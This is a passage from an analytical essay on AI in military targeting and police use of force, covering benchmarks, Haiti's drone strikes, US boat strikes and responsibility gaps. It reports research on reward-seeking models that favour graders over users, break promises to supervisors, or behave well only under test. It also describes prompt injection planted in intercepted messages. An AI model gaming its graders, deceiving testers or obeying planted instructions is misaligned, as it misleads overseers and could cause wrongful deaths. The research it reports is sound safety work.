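Better AI would probably help most with contradictions like these, because finding them takes patience and fast reading more than insight. The schoolteacher who bought the rocket commander's old phone probably calls his school every morning and has never called a fighter. An officer with 20 seconds won't notice that the pattern of calls changed in March, but a program that reads the whole record might. Misread images should also become rarer, because a model that uses the whole scene can infer that a large machine crossing a wheat field in August is probably a harvester.

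A capable system could also recognize that it has too little information and request a drone to photograph the man at his front door. The photograph would supply the missing fact if the army had a drone available and was willing to wait.

### Facts that nobody recorded

Sometimes the records lack the information an AI would need. Suppose the fourteen people on the ground floor arrived on foot after dark, under cloud, with their phones off, and no sensor recorded them. Even a more capable AI couldn't discover them by reasoning about the records. It could only estimate how often houses like this one have hidden occupants.

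Statisticians call the error that remains after the best possible use of the evidence irreducible error. Suppose 1,000 houses produce exactly the same evidence, and 970 contain a fighter while 30 contain a civilian. A program has no basis for treating any of them differently. If it recommends striking them all, 30 strikes will be wrong, and if it recommends striking none, 970 fighters will go free. The best possible program would report that each house has a 3 per cent chance of containing a civilian, and somebody would still have to decide whether that is low enough. Once a program has extracted everything the evidence contains, better reasoning can't separate these houses, though new evidence, such as the photograph at the door, can.

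An army that wanted no wrongful strikes could attack only when the chance of one was zero, which almost never happens in war.

Other facts don't exist yet when the officer decides. A child can come home while a missile is in the air. A camera and good software on the missile could divert it, but not in the last few seconds. Intentions are also hard to observe. A man running towards a wall may be fleeing or looking for a place to shoot from, and he may not have decided which.

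An enemy can deliberately make these errors more likely. The law of war forbids fighters to attack while posing as civilians, but some do it anyway, and the better their disguise, the more civilians fit the same evidence. An enemy can also make civilians look like fighters. A rocket commander who suspects that his phone is being tracked might sell it cheaply to a schoolteacher, expecting the strike to disgrace the army that carries it out. If software learned to detect this trick, the enemy would have a reason to invent another, and could use AI to do so.

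### Two commanders and one house

Suppose the military intelligence is perfect. A rocket commander is upstairs, and bombing the building would also kill six neighbours. His crews kill about four people a week in a city across the border. Killing him would stop their attacks for two weeks, until his deputy takes over.

Colonel Haas approves the strike. Two weeks without rocket fire would save about eight lives in the city, and Haas thinks even a brief pause is a substantial military advantage. Colonel Reyes refuses. The war will probably last for years, so Reyes thinks a two-week pause is a small gain and six deaths are excessive for it.

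Two colonels could agree on every fact, reach different decisions, and each defend the decision in front of a military lawyer. This is possible because the rule of proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage but doesn't set how much harm a given advantage justifies. In 2000, a committee that had reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would be unlikely to weigh harm and advantage in the same way, and that commanders from different countries would not always agree in close cases. It also thought that many cases are clear, so the problem is limited to the hard ones.

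AI can narrow that band. Many disagreements about proportionality are about facts, such as how many people are in the house or how soon the deputy could take over, and better estimates would settle some of them. They would not settle the disagreement between Haas and Reyes. Engineers could train a program on thousands of past decisions by commanders, and it might predict the majority's choice 95 per cent of the time. That figure would measure agreement with those commanders. If most of them thought like Haas, the program would approve the strikes Haas would approve wherever it was used, with no commander like Reyes there to refuse one.

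Officers could not tell whether a very intelligent machine had found the correct exchange rate, if one exists, because they would have no accepted answer to compare with the machine's.

### What the best models can do in December 2026

The latest general-purpose models are far more capable than the ones in the experiments on simulated crises. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of largely software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's "time horizon" is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

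The models did worse where the work called for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is some reason to doubt that they could settle the dispute between the two colonels.

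In another November evaluation, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models ordinary office tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for any army that hopes to have an AI check the targets the AI itself has chosen.

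OpenAI's internal figures are similarly mixed. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October, twice the share in March. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing one specialized kind of code. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what models can do in real work, and that the gap is widening. But OpenAI's overall success rate doubled in those seven months, so his argument is better as a warning about today's models than as a forecast.

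What would a 27-hour horizon mean for checking targets? Assume, very roughly, that a model is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work. A check that takes a skilled person ten minutes would then fail with a probability of

1 − 0.5^(10 ÷ 1,620) ≈ 0.4 per cent

where 1,620 is the number of minutes in 27 hours. Over the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign, that comes to about 55 failed checks. For a 95 per cent chance of none, the horizon would have to be about 29,000 hours. That is ten doublings away, or three years at the current pace.

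Models fail even at tasks that take a person a few seconds, so the assumption behind this calculation, that they fail only at long tasks, is wrong. The three-year figure is therefore less encouraging than it looks for people who hope for a machine that makes no errors.

### Why a brilliant model fails at easy things

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people find simple. In one, a model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and when a model had to succeed consistently across a family, the average fell to 85.8 per cent.

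Most of that drop comes from errors compounding. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97), even if nothing else goes wrong. Across all 18 models in the study, 73 per cent of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Counting things in a picture is similar to estimating how many people are in a courtyard, which a targeting system has to do.

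Agents that carry out errands show the same inconsistency. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test in which models handle emails, calendars and bills, with some outdated information and phishing messages mixed in. The top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, attempted each task three times under identical conditions and succeeded every time on fewer than half of them. In about a tenth of the attempts that produced the right result, the agent broke a safety requirement.

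A program can have a high average accuracy despite failures like these because the average counts every case equally and most cases are ordinary. Suppose a targeting program judges 1,000 cases, and gets 99.9 per cent of the 980 ordinary ones right but only half of the 20 strange ones. It makes about 11 errors, so its accuracy is almost 99 per cent. If the war then moves to a city where 200 cases in 1,000 are strange, the same program makes about 101 errors per 1,000 cases.

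An average also doesn't measure how bad each error is. Two programs could both identify 99 per cent of buildings correctly, even if one mistakes some empty sheds for garages and the other mistakes some schools for barracks.

None of the models in these tests was a weapon, and a military could train a narrower system that does much better at its one job. The difficulty would be grading its strikes during training. Newsroom America attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A computer can grade a proof or a program instantly, but grading a strike requires finding out who was in the house, which armies often don't do.

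### Pleasing the grader

Suppose an army trains a targeting model anyway and scores it by whether officers approve its proposals. The model will get better at proposing targets that officers approve. Usually those will be real targets, but officers also approve targets when the file leaves out evidence that casts doubt on them, so training would reinforce those omissions too. If the army instead scored the model on its own reports after each strike, and staff recorded the dead schoolteacher as a rocket commander, training would reward the model for choosing him.

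A model can come to pursue the grader's approval more generally, a tendency called reward-seeking. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a tester asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

The tendency is hard to measure, because a model that wants to do the job and a model that wants a good grade behave identically whenever the grader rewards the job. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two. They took two copies of the same model and trained both on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style while users or developers prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed this. Both copies then wrote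 code, and the team calculated

grader gap = share of outputs in the style when the grader favours it − share when the grader opposes it

A large positive gap means that the model favors the grader over the people it is supposed to serve. As a check, the team measured the gap in a model that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had deliberately trained to cheat its graders. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

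The researchers then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while the model's response to other authorities changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then faced a task it could finish only with that tool. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more late in training than early on.

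That run was meant only to increase capability and included no safety training, and o3 is now an old model, so the results don't establish how strongly today's released models seek reward. Some people see signs of reward seeking in today's models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, an experienced user, gives his impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

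An AI weapon that had learned to be careful because testers reward care would do well in every test, but might behave differently in a war, where nobody scores its choices. More test cases would not expose the problem if the system could tell that they were tests. An ordinary image classifier is too simple to have this problem, since it cannot represent its testers or make plans. The concern applies to general models that can do both, which are what most people have in mind when they imagine a machine wise enough to be trusted with force.

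Developers can't yet rule out misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In an August 2026 report on the risks from its own models, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Its best guess was that the risk is low, but mainly because the models' abilities are limited, and less because of safeguards or training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

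If METR is right, a more capable system would be better at finding out who is in the house, but the main reason for believing that its aims are harmless would be weaker.

### When someone else tampers with it

An AI that perceives perfectly and has good goals can still do harm if an enemy tampers with it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lists enemy cyber attacks, spoofing and infiltration of the supply chain among the possible causes of failure. An intruder might choose what the weapon hits by altering the coordinates in a database, adding mislabelled pictures to the training set, or replacing a software update with a doctored one.

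Language models give an enemy another, easier way to cause errors, because they read text that strangers wrote. An enemy who knows that a model searches intercepted messages could have two men talk over an open line about a fictitious headquarters in a school basement. This could fool a human analyst too, but a message can also contain instructions to the model, and models sometimes follow them. Stronger models resist crude attempts better, but they also read far more material, so the enemy has more places to plant false information or instructions.

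More capable AI would help both those who attack weapons software and those who defend it. Mowshowitz's *AI #162* reports that Anthropic believed its Mythos model was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company had models of that class in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, so that other firms could first use them to find and repair their own security weaknesses. Militaries could do the same with their weapons software, but a successful attack could still affect every weapon running that software at once.

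### Would the machine refuse?

Wrongful orders, one of the four errors, would still be possible even if the machine had no hidden aims and no one had broken into it. Kenneth Roth, a former executive director of Human Rights Watch, argues that autonomous weapons would remove an important protection against such orders, because soldiers told to fire on protesters may refuse and machines would not.

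The protection is real but unreliable. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, and went to prison for it. Other officers obeyed, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. But Roth's point doesn't depend on soldiers usually refusing. A ruler who needs thousands of soldiers has to worry about how many will obey, and so may never give some orders. A ruler with machines needs the loyalty of only a few operators and technicians. Greater accuracy would make this worse, because the order might be easier to give if the machines could pick out the organizers in a crowd and spare everybody else.

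One reply is that engineers could build a machine to refuse unlawful orders. Arkin's ethical governor already blocks any shot that breaks one of its prohibitions. Such a machine might refuse more dependably than soldiers do, because it has no family to protect and no fear of prison, and every copy would refuse. A government planning a massacre could not then use these machines to carry it out.

The reply works only if someone defines "unlawful" and the definition doesn't change. If the government that owns the weapons writes the list of prohibitions, it can also change the list. It can pass a law that classifies a banned demonstration as an armed rebellion, and a machine that checks orders against domestic law would then accept an order to use force against the demonstrators. A government that has a copy of the model can also retrain it, whereas Xu's superiors could not change his conscience.

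Giving the list to someone else creates other problems. A court could hold it and approve changes, which would help in countries with independent courts but would do very little in the countries where soldiers are most likely to receive such orders. An international body would need access to secret weapons. If the manufacturer holds the list, a private company gains a veto over a country's defence.

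An officer can also lie to the machine. If he describes the crowd as armed attackers and supplies doctored video, a machine that strictly obeys the law may still fire. Soldiers in the street can see the crowd for themselves, which is partly why they sometimes refuse to fire.

Allowing a machine to refuse orders can also conflict with keeping it under human control. Because its aims might be misaligned, people should always be able to stop and correct it. A machine that can overrule its commanders seems to undermine that. Both demands can be met if the only order it may refuse is an order to fire, and it may never resist a shutdown or act on its own to stop someone else. A wrongful refusal could still get people killed when the machine is guarding them from attack, and an enemy who learned what triggers a refusal would imitate it.

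### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, a dispute over who sets such limits became public. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop the two exceptions in its contract, one for fully autonomous weapons and one for mass surveillance of Americans.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's refusal in a statement on February 26. He wrote that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons lack the critical judgment of professional troops and need safeguards that don't yet exist. But he called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make these systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

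Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal. He said it was asking only to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

Going by these statements, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed mainly about who decides how Claude is used, and hardly at all about what the Pentagon should do with it that year. The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected governments, not their suppliers, should determine how a country defends itself. But "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit when American policy already permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. Anthropic's exception was also narrow. It did not stop officers from using Claude within Maven to plan the strikes on Iran, because people approved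 those strikes.

President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. On March 26, federal judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the government. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate blacklisting order while it considered the company's challenge. Both cases concern whether the government may punish a company for its position, and neither ruling settled who should set the limits on a military AI.

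By October the dispute had eased. In a long public reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that he did not want to "re-ignite conflict" over the events of February. He still counted the company's stand among the costly things it had done for safety and gave no sign of regretting it.

Amodei's stated objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability, so better models and safeguards could remove it. They would not remove Roth's objection, which applies even to a machine that works perfectly.

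## Is force against criminals harder to get right than force against armies?

Even a machine that works perfectly would need a rule about whom it may kill, and that rule is much stricter for police than for armies. Police may not kill people just for being criminals, while soldiers at war may usually attack enemy soldiers, even sleeping ones, just for being on the other side, unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

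Suppose the country is at peace and the man asleep upstairs in the house on the edge of town is a gang boss instead of a rocket commander. He has ordered a dozen murders. The police know exactly who and where he is, and their drone kills him and nobody else. Even without a targeting error, the killing would almost certainly be unlawful, because he was threatening nobody at that moment and officers could have surrounded the house and arrested him.

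### When police may kill

The usual international standard is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990). Under these principles, officers should try other means before using force, as far as possible. They may use firearms only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few similar cases, and only when milder means would not work. They should identify themselves and give a warning, unless that would put somebody at risk. They may kill intentionally only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Afterwards, they must get medical help for anyone they injured, including the suspect. The principles are not a treaty, but courts and UN bodies use them to interpret the right to life, which binding treaties protect.

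Proportionality also means something different in policing. In war it protects only bystanders, and an enemy soldier's death is not weighed as a harm. Police have to weigh the suspect's life too. A machine that applied the army's rule to a bank robbery would give no weight to the robber's life.

A police machine has more to get right than a military one. It must identify the man, predict whether he is about to kill someone, and predict whether anything short of killing him would prevent it. Heller's case for accurate machines relies on things an attacker can see, such as a uniform, but no clothing shows that a person is about to commit murder. A gun in someone's hand is better evidence, though the person holding it could be a shopkeeper frightened of burglars.

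People who are about to kill are also very rare. Suppose police robots encounter 1,000,000 people in a year, and ten of those people are about to kill somebody. If the robots recognize all ten and misjudge one in 10,000 of the others, they would open fire on about 110 people, about 100 of whom had threatened nobody.

A case from Gibraltar shows how identifying a suspect correctly can still lead to a wrongful killing. In March 1988, British soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) who they believed were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three were planning a bombing, but they had no weapons or detonator on them, and the car they had parked contained no bomb. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed they needed to shoot, but ruled by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life. It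 did so partly because the authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar instead of stopping them at the border, and had not allowed enough for the chance that their intelligence was wrong.

Police also leave it to the courts to decide guilt, and some mistakes are reversible because a court can release someone who was wrongly arrested. If detectives arrest a schoolteacher because he bought a gang boss's old phone, he can tell them where he got it and be home within days. Arrest is less safe where the courts barely function. According to the United Nations (2026), 82 per cent of prisoners in Haiti are awaiting trial, prisons hold about three times as many people as they have room for, and 49 inmates died in the first half of 2026.

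### Heyns and the robot that can wait

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016, thought autonomous weapons were even harder to justify in policing than in war. The University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop* describes his presentation to the UN General Assembly, which gave examples of armed machines already on sale for controlling demonstrations, guarding buildings and hunting escapees. Heyns said that a remote-controlled armed drone can hardly use the minimum force required or help people in need, as police officers are supposed to, and he considered autonomous weapons even more troubling.

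His main reason was that police have a duty to protect the public, whereas soldiers have no such duty to the enemy. He also thought that judging whether force is necessary requires more personal involvement from the officer than attacking a military target does. He did not object to every automated function. He thought technology could improve a person's decisions if that person kept meaningful control, and that the law should then expect more of them.

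Programming a machine to obey local law would not be enough, because a robot that perfectly followed a permissive national law could kill people whom international standards protect. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns called for a concerted effort to bring domestic laws on police use of force into line with those standards.

The best reply starts from Arkin's point that a robot does not need to protect itself. Police officers often shoot because they fear for their own lives. If a man with a knife corners a robot, killing him protects nobody's life, so the robot has no lawful reason to kill him. The robot can let him stab it while it blocks the door and waits for officers to arrest him. It could also carry a phone to a man who has barricaded himself in, or keep a camera on him all night, so that officers don't have to rush the building.

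This is a good argument for police robots, but mostly for unarmed ones, because all these tasks can be done without a gun. A robot could lawfully use a gun mainly to protect other people, for example when a man is about to shoot a hostage. In those cases the robot would have the least time to act, and the man's intentions would be least certain. A robot with a stun gun would be less dangerous, though stun guns occasionally kill.

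Heyns (2017) also asked whether human rights might favour autonomous weapons in some circumstances, and concluded that the rights to life and dignity would rule out full autonomy even then. Better accuracy can't answer the argument from dignity, which is that a machine shouldn't make the decision at all. People who care mainly about how many are wrongly killed will find this argument less convincing. It is not obvious that a suspect whom a panicking officer shoots by mistake is treated with more dignity than one who survives because a robot waited.

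### Haiti's explosive drones

There is hardly any evidence about autonomous weapons in policing. The closest comes from remote strikes on suspected criminals in Haiti and at sea. These strikes show how governments behave when they can kill suspects without sending anyone to arrest them, but not how well a machine would choose targets, because people chose them.

Gangs control large parts of Haiti, including much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Since March 2025 a government task force has attacked them with small drones carrying explosives. The task force includes Haitian police and contractors from Vectus Global, a private military company run by Erik Prince, who founded the security firm Blackwater. Operators watch live video from the drones, steer them, and detonate the explosives.

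Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 operations between March 1, 2025, and January 21, 2026. The dead included at least 43 adults who were reportedly not gang members, and 17 children. Another 738 people were injured, at least 49 of whom were reportedly not gang members. The deadliest operation killed 57 people.

The best-known attack happened on September 20, 2025, in the Simon Pelé neighbourhood of the capital. A drone exploded near a recreation complex where the local gang's leader was giving presents to children to celebrate his birthday. Reports of the toll differ. Human Rights Watch found that the explosion killed ten people who were not in the gang, nine of them children aged 3 to 12, while the United Nations' *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) lists four children killed and nine injured in the strikes that day.

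The 60 adults and children make up about 5 per cent of the dead. The operators picked the right person 95 per cent of the time only if the other 1,183 were correctly classed as gang members, and no court decided that they were. Human Rights Watch drew on data from several organizations working in Haiti. The government and Vectus Global did not answer its questions and don't appear to have published any test for gang membership.

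The UN's figures for July to September 2025 give some reason for doubt. Ground operations accounted for 66 per cent of the people killed or injured in security operations that quarter, which leaves roughly 380 for the drones. The UN counted 39 of the drone casualties, 19 women and 20 children, as residents with no gang ties. It is hard to believe that drones striking crowded neighbourhoods hit no adult male bystanders. More likely, people on the ground assumed that the dead men were gang members, much as Israeli officers checked only that a target on Lavender's list was male.

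Gang membership is also hard to define. Gangs use boys to run errands, watch for the police and collect extortion money, and residents who refuse to cooperate risk being killed. From a drone, a lookout who joined willingly looks the same as one whom the gang forced to join, and classifying either as a gang member would be correct. In August 2026, fighting with security forces in the commune of Gressier killed at least 32 boys aged 14 to 16 whom a gang had forcibly recruited, according to Africa Global Village's *Haiti*, which summarizes a UN report.

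Under the police standard, membership would not justify the killings anyway. In seven videos of drone attacks that Human Rights Watch analysed, some people were armed, but none seemed to be committing violence or posing an imminent threat to life. Reuters' *Gangs tighten grip on Haiti despite more aggressive policing, UN report finds* (2026) reports that the UN's human rights office thought some or even most of the drone and helicopter strikes could be called targeted killings. The office said that police operations against individuals should aim only to arrest and detain them. It also found no sign that anyone had begun investigating whether the operations were legal.

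The government could reply that arrest is often impossible. Gangs have driven the police out of whole neighbourhoods, and eight officers died in operations during that quarter of 2025. This would justify a strike on gunmen who were attacking a village, but not an attack on a birthday party.

There is no complete count for the strikes since January. BINUH's *Haiti* (2026), a statement from the UN office in the country, reports that drones killed or injured nine people without gang ties, six of them children, from April to June 2026. For July to September, the UN reported four killed and ten injured, apparently counting only residents. These numbers are well below the 39 of a year earlier. The operators may have become more careful, or investigators may be missing more cases.

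Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026), reported from Port-au-Prince and published on December 2, says the strikes continue but have slowed recently because gangs have left some of the central districts where drones struck most often. Salvadoran troops who arrived in late October now use explosive drones too, and three of them died in an accident with their own drones. Il Post puts the total killed over 21 months at hundreds, perhaps thousands. Human Rights Watch's count of 1,243 is therefore a minimum, and it ended more than ten months ago.

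### Boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific

On September 2, 2025, the United States began destroying boats that it says carry drugs through the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. As of the most recent strike, on November 30, 2026, the strikes had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to a CNN count in Scripps News' *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*. ABP Live's *6 Killed As US Strikes 'Narco-Trafficking' Boat In Caribbean* (2026) reports at least 246 deaths.

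The government avoids the police standard by saying it is at war. It told Congress that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the people on the boats are "unlawful combatants", whom it may kill without going to court. Bertrand (2026), in *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes*, reports that a classified legal opinion supports this and covers a secret list of at least two dozen cartels and suspected traffickers. The administration calls the strikes self-defence on the grounds that the drugs kill Americans.

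Most of the legal objections are to the claim that the US is at war with smugglers. Under international law, a state is in an armed conflict with a group only if the group is organized and the two sides are engaged in prolonged armed violence, whatever the government announces. Smugglers who sell a deadly product are committing a serious crime, but they are not fighting the US military, and officials say no American service member has been harmed in the strikes. Haiti's gangs, which hold territory and fight the police for it, would fit the definition better. Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026) reports that Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, concluded in September 2026 that the boat strikes were unlawful and could plausibly amount to crimes against humanity.

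If there is no war, the killings are very hard to defend. Bertrand notes that the Coast Guard has continued to stop drug boats in the eastern Pacific and seize their cargo without lethal force. Killing the crew can hardly be strictly unavoidable when another branch of the same government regularly arrests crews instead.

The Coast Guard also finds out whether it was right, because it searches the boat. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican critic of the strikes, has said that roughly a quarter of the boats the Coast Guard boards have no drugs. If that share applied to the 81 destroyed vessels, about 20 would have had none. The true number could be much lower, because the military may choose its targets on better intelligence than the Coast Guard has. But the evidence usually burns or sinks with the boat, and the administration has not publicly shown that the boats carried drugs or that the crews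 belonged to cartels.

In a case now in court, Ecuadorian fishermen say that two armed drones from an American vessel hit their boat in March 2026, severely burning two of the 17 crew. Ecuador's navy had inspected the boat hours earlier and found nothing illegal. If their account is true, this was a misidentification that better intelligence could have prevented. The strongest objection to most of the other strikes applies even if the people killed were smugglers, because the legal punishment for smuggling is prison, not death.

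The first attack may have been illegal even under the rules of war. Two men survived the first missile and were clinging to the wreckage when a second strike killed them, according to KBIA's *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 1, leaves 2 survivors* (2026). The White House said the military acted in self-defence to make sure the boat was destroyed. A source cited in CBS News's *4 killed in latest strike on alleged drug boat off Latin America* said the men were trying to climb back aboard, allegedly to salvage drugs. But the law of war protects shipwrecked people who are not fighting, and the Pentagon's manual gives an order to fire on them as an example of a clearly illegal order.

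Members of Congress who watched the video disagreed about it. Jim Himes, a Democrat, called it one of the most troubling things he had seen in public service, while Tom Cotton, a Republican, saw nothing disturbing in it. They had seen the same footage, so a sharper camera would not have narrowed their disagreement.

The Pentagon's inspector general is examining whether the military followed the six-phase targeting cycle in the strikes, but not whether the strikes were legal. If the main error was deciding to treat smugglers as enemy soldiers, the military could have followed all six phases and still killed 249 people unlawfully.

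### Does removing crime bosses save lives?

Someone might defend such killings by their results. If killing a gang boss prevented fifty murders, the police standard would seem to protect one guilty man and let fifty innocent people die. Economists and political scientists have tested, mostly in Mexico, whether removing leaders reduces violence.

Gabriela Calderón and colleagues, in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (2015), studied municipalities where the authorities had captured or killed a cartel leader or one of his lieutenants during the campaign against drug cartels that the Mexican government began in December 2006. For each municipality, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other municipalities whose earlier murder rates had followed the same path, to estimate what would have happened without the capture or killing. Comparing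 murders before and after would have been misleading, because violence was rising in much of the country anyway.

Suppose a town and its synthetic control both have 10 murders a month. After the leader's removal, the town has 16 and the control has 12. The estimated effect is 4 extra murders a month rather than 6, because the other 2 would probably have happened anyway.

The team found that removing leaders increased violence. Drug-related killings rose mostly in the first six months, while murders among the rest of the population stayed higher for longer. Removing lieutenants seemed to increase violence only along important transport routes. One likely explanation is that deputies and rival cartels fight over the vacancy, and gunmen who no longer answer to a boss turn to robbing and extorting local people.

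The method can't fully rule out that the authorities went after leaders in places where violence was about to rise for other reasons. But Jason Lindo and María Padilla-Romo, in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* (2018), found a similar pattern using the timing of captures. Murders rose substantially where the authorities caught a leader, and less in other places where his organization operated.

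These studies count against killing cartel leaders to save lives, and they undermine the idea that a perfectly accurate strike on the right man would reliably protect the public. They don't show that arresting leaders is safer, because Calderón and colleagues combined captures with killings, and Lindo and Padilla-Romo studied captures. They also don't show that governments should leave leaders alone, since a cartel that nobody challenges may do more harm over 20 years than a war of succession does in one.

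In Haiti, every top gang leader was still at large in March 2026 despite the drones, according to the UN's *Interim report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2026). Corrupt officials often warned leaders before an operation, and the leaders fled with their most trusted men, leaving junior members behind. Many members of weakened gangs joined other gangs. Some gangs also used the harm that drones did to residents to strengthen their hold, for example by paying for funerals and medical care.

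The same experts found, however, that the strikes had unsettled gang members and, together with other operations, slowed the gangs' advance in the capital. A clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had helped the police take a strategic mountain checkpoint near Kenscoff, an area where gangs killed 164 civilians in July and August. He nodded with resignation when asked whether the drones also do good. But in July the UN Secretary-General reported that security operations had not significantly reduced the gangs' capacity for violence.

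### Dallas and San Francisco

American police first used a robot to kill someone on July 8, 2016. Micah Johnson had shot dead five police officers in Dallas and was holding out in a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, officers attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to him and detonated the explosive. A grand jury later declined to charge anyone.

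The killing is easier to defend than the strikes in Haiti. Johnson was heavily armed, had told negotiators that he wanted to kill more officers, and claimed to have planted bombs. The police chief, David Brown, said that the other options he saw would have put officers in grave danger. Critics answered that Johnson was cornered, so the police could have kept their distance and waited, or sent the robot in with tear gas. A remote-controlled robot makes both waiting and killing safer for the police, and the police chose between them without any input from the robot.

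On November 29, 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let the police use robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would do. The police said they had no plans to give robots guns but might equip them with explosives. A week later, after protests, the board banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

Other American rules are patchy. North Dakota has banned lethal weapons on police drones since 2015, but its law does not ban less lethal ones such as stun guns. In 2023, Massachusetts legislators introduced a bill that would ban most armed robots, with exceptions for the military and bomb disposal.

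An international agreement may not fill the gaps. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) expects police as well as armies to use autonomous weapons, and argues that human rights law covers both uses. But the text the experts agreed on in Geneva refers only to the law of war. A treaty based on it could restrict a drone that hunts soldiers but let each country decide whether its police may use the same drone against suspects.

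## Is anyone morally to blame when the machine is wrong?

Some philosophers think that when a military drone or a police robot kills the wrong person, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed, because a machine made the decisive choice. They call a wrongful harm of this kind a responsibility gap.

The idea goes back to 2004, when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, wrote about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. In his view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do about them. A maker passes control to the user by explaining in a manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is therefore at fault, though the maker is to blame if the candle explodes. This division of responsibility breaks down with a lift that learns from the traffic in a building. If it leaves an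 executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, the maker can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, and the owner couldn't have predicted the delay either.

Three years later, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument against autonomous weapons. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes, above all the deaths of civilians.
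2. Nobody is responsible for something they could not control.
3. Programmers cannot predict or control what an autonomous weapon will choose to attack.
4. The commander who launches it does not choose its targets.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He writes that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their families have a right to know who was responsible and why it happened. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, as he thinks anti-personnel mines already do.

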